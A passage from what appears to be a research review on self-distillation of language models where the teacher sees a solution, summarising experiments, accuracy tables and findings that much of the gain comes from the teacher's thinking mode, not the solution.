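According to Robert and Qader, a teacher model with the solution in its prompt often gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", because it has nothing left to work out. The student model then learns to use these words less, even though it still has to find the answer. They cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which this kind of training lowered accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms for models that reason at length, but helped models trained mainly to follow instructions. This is another case of train-test mismatch, but it is harder to detect because there are no written traces to inspect.

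Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested how well a teacher model can use a supplied solution. On mathematics problems that Qwen3 models had failed 12 times in a row, three sizes of the model succeeded in 0% to 3% of new attempts without the solution and 41% to 64% with it. But when the researchers showed the models with the solution the start of an attempt containing an error and asked whether it was correct so far, they flagged only 13% to 26% of the errors. A teacher can evidently reach the right answer by following the supplied solution, without identifying where the student went wrong.

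### Answer only, full solution or an unrelated one

If the benefit comes from the teacher's extra information, a full solution should help more than a bare answer, and either should help more than the solution to a different problem. Li and colleagues tested this with five models. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems, with the change from the untrained models in brackets. The columns separate training with attempts limited to 256 tokens from training with a limit of 1,024.

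| What the teacher sees | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 50.5% (+0.9) | 48.6% (−1.0) |
| An unrelated problem with its solution | 48.9% (−0.7) | 48.5% (−1.0) |
| Correct answer only | 45.9% (−3.7) | 44.6% (−5.0) |

The full solution did best, but with longer attempts it was no better than the solution to an unrelated problem. The correct answer alone did the most harm.

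Li and colleagues then tried wrong answers, using problems whose answers are whole numbers. Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 34.0% before training, rose to 39.9% with correct answers and to 40.8% and 42.2% with two kinds of wrong answers. OLMo-3-7B-Think fell from 63.5% to 57.4% with correct answers and to 56.9% and 58.9% with the wrong ones. Training helped one model and hurt the other, and it made little difference whether the answers were correct.

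The amount of information didn't predict the outcome either. Each kind of text shifted the teacher's predictions away from the student's, with an average divergence of 0.016 for the correct answer, 0.054 for an unrelated solution, 0.108 for the full solution and 0.179 for the full solution with a long reasoning trace. The correct answer alone had the weakest signal and the worst average result. But adding the long trace to the full solution lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 35.3% to 30.8% and left OLMo-3-7B-Think's almost unchanged.

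These results fit poorly with the idea that the student absorbs the solution. Any text in the teacher's prompt changes how the teacher continues the student's attempt, and training passes that change on to the student, whether or not the text is related to the problem. In their review, Robert and Qader tentatively rank such information by risk, and they place the bare answer highest because the student cannot reconstruct it. Li and colleagues' averages agree with that ranking, but their wrong-answer results suggest that the reason may be different.

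### How much of the gain comes from the solution?

A second difference between teacher and student complicates many of these experiments. Qwen3 models can reason at length in a separate block before answering, or skip it, and researchers often turn this thinking mode on for the teacher and off for the student. The student can then learn from the teacher even if neither is given the solution.

Li and colleagues found this when they trained three sizes of Qwen3 with a thinking teacher and a non-thinking student, then tested the student with thinking on. Average accuracy rose from 53.5% to 56.2% when the teacher had the full solution, and to 55.4% when it had only the problem. By this estimate, about 70% of the gain did not come from the solution. They matched the thinking modes in the comparison of answers and solutions above to rule out this effect.

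Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, studied the question more systematically. They collected 5,319 mathematics problems and prepared six versions of the extra information for each, from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace. Every version ends with the same answer, so only the reasoning differs. With a thinking teacher and a non-thinking student, Qwen3-1.7B made these gains on new problems with thinking on:

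| What the teacher sees | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Problem only | +1.80 |
| Problem and a wrong answer | +1.67 |
| Correct answer only | +2.41 |
| Main idea and answer | +2.15 |
| Key steps and answer | +2.80 |
| Polished solution | +3.10 |
| Summary of the reasoning | +2.54 |
| Full reasoning trace | +2.38 |

Most of the improvement again came without any answer. The polished solution added another 1.3 points, which is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the full trace added 2.0 points halfway through training. By the end, every version tested had made that model worse than before training, though the full trace lowered its performance the least.

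In Qiu and Agarwal's tests with thinking off, giving the teacher the solution sometimes hurt the student's performance. After 100 updates, students whose teacher saw only the problem did better than those whose teacher also saw the solution, by 15.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 for the 8-billion-parameter one. There was little difference for the smallest model. They call this pattern "reasoning arbitrage", meaning that the student gains from the teacher's thinking mode, not from its access to the answer.

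### When the solution does help

When Zhang and colleagues turned on thinking for the student during training, both models got worse instead of better, even though the problems and the teacher's information stayed the same. This probably explains why a bare answer helped in their main experiment but hurt on average in Li and colleagues' tests, where models that could think did so during training.

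Suppressed doubt could explain these losses, but the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that the teacher discouraged words such as "wait" and "but" whether or not the student was thinking, yet only thinking students got worse. Relaxing the training pressure on those words hardly changed how often the student used them. The two cases did differ in which attempts the teacher favored. With a full trace, it favored correct attempts when the student wasn't thinking and incorrect ones when the student was.

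Li and colleagues found that self-distillation works best in small amounts. With attempts of 256 tokens, using the full solution raised accuracy by 4.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.4 for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, but lowered it by 5.1 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a stronger reasoning model. Fifty updates took Qwen3-1.7B from 34.0% to 38.0% in 0.66 hours of GPU time, while reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers took 114 hours to reach 37.1%. On the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the same amount of self-distillation lowered average accuracy by 2.2 and 3.3 points, while reinforcement learning changed it by less than one point.

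Qiu and Agarwal also tried returning to written explanations. The teacher used the solution to write corrections of the student's mistakes, and the student was trained on those that were correct and made sense on their own. The student learned to predict similar corrections, but without the solution it recovered from mistakes less often than after ordinary self-distillation. Training on corrections alone lowered accuracy on competition problems by 7.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. The recovery test had only 20 to 25 held-out questions per model, and the models could already solve most of them, so the test could easily have missed a benefit.

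Qiu and Agarwal's tests of a variant called Purified OPSD give the best evidence that the solution itself can help. The variant discounts whatever the teacher would predict from the solution alone, and keeps the target close to what the original model predicts from the problem alone. Its aim resembles RORA's. Qiu and Agarwal turned thinking on for both copies of the model. Without the solution, teacher and student would have started out identical and the student would have learned nothing, so any gain had to come from the solution. After 100 updates, the purified version was 0.7 to 1.9 points above the untrained Qwen3 models, while the standard method was 1.9 to 3.6 points below them. On OLMo-3-7B-Think, which started at 55.8%, the purified version reached 58.5% and the standard one fell to 52.4%, though both used the same solutions and the same measure of divergence.
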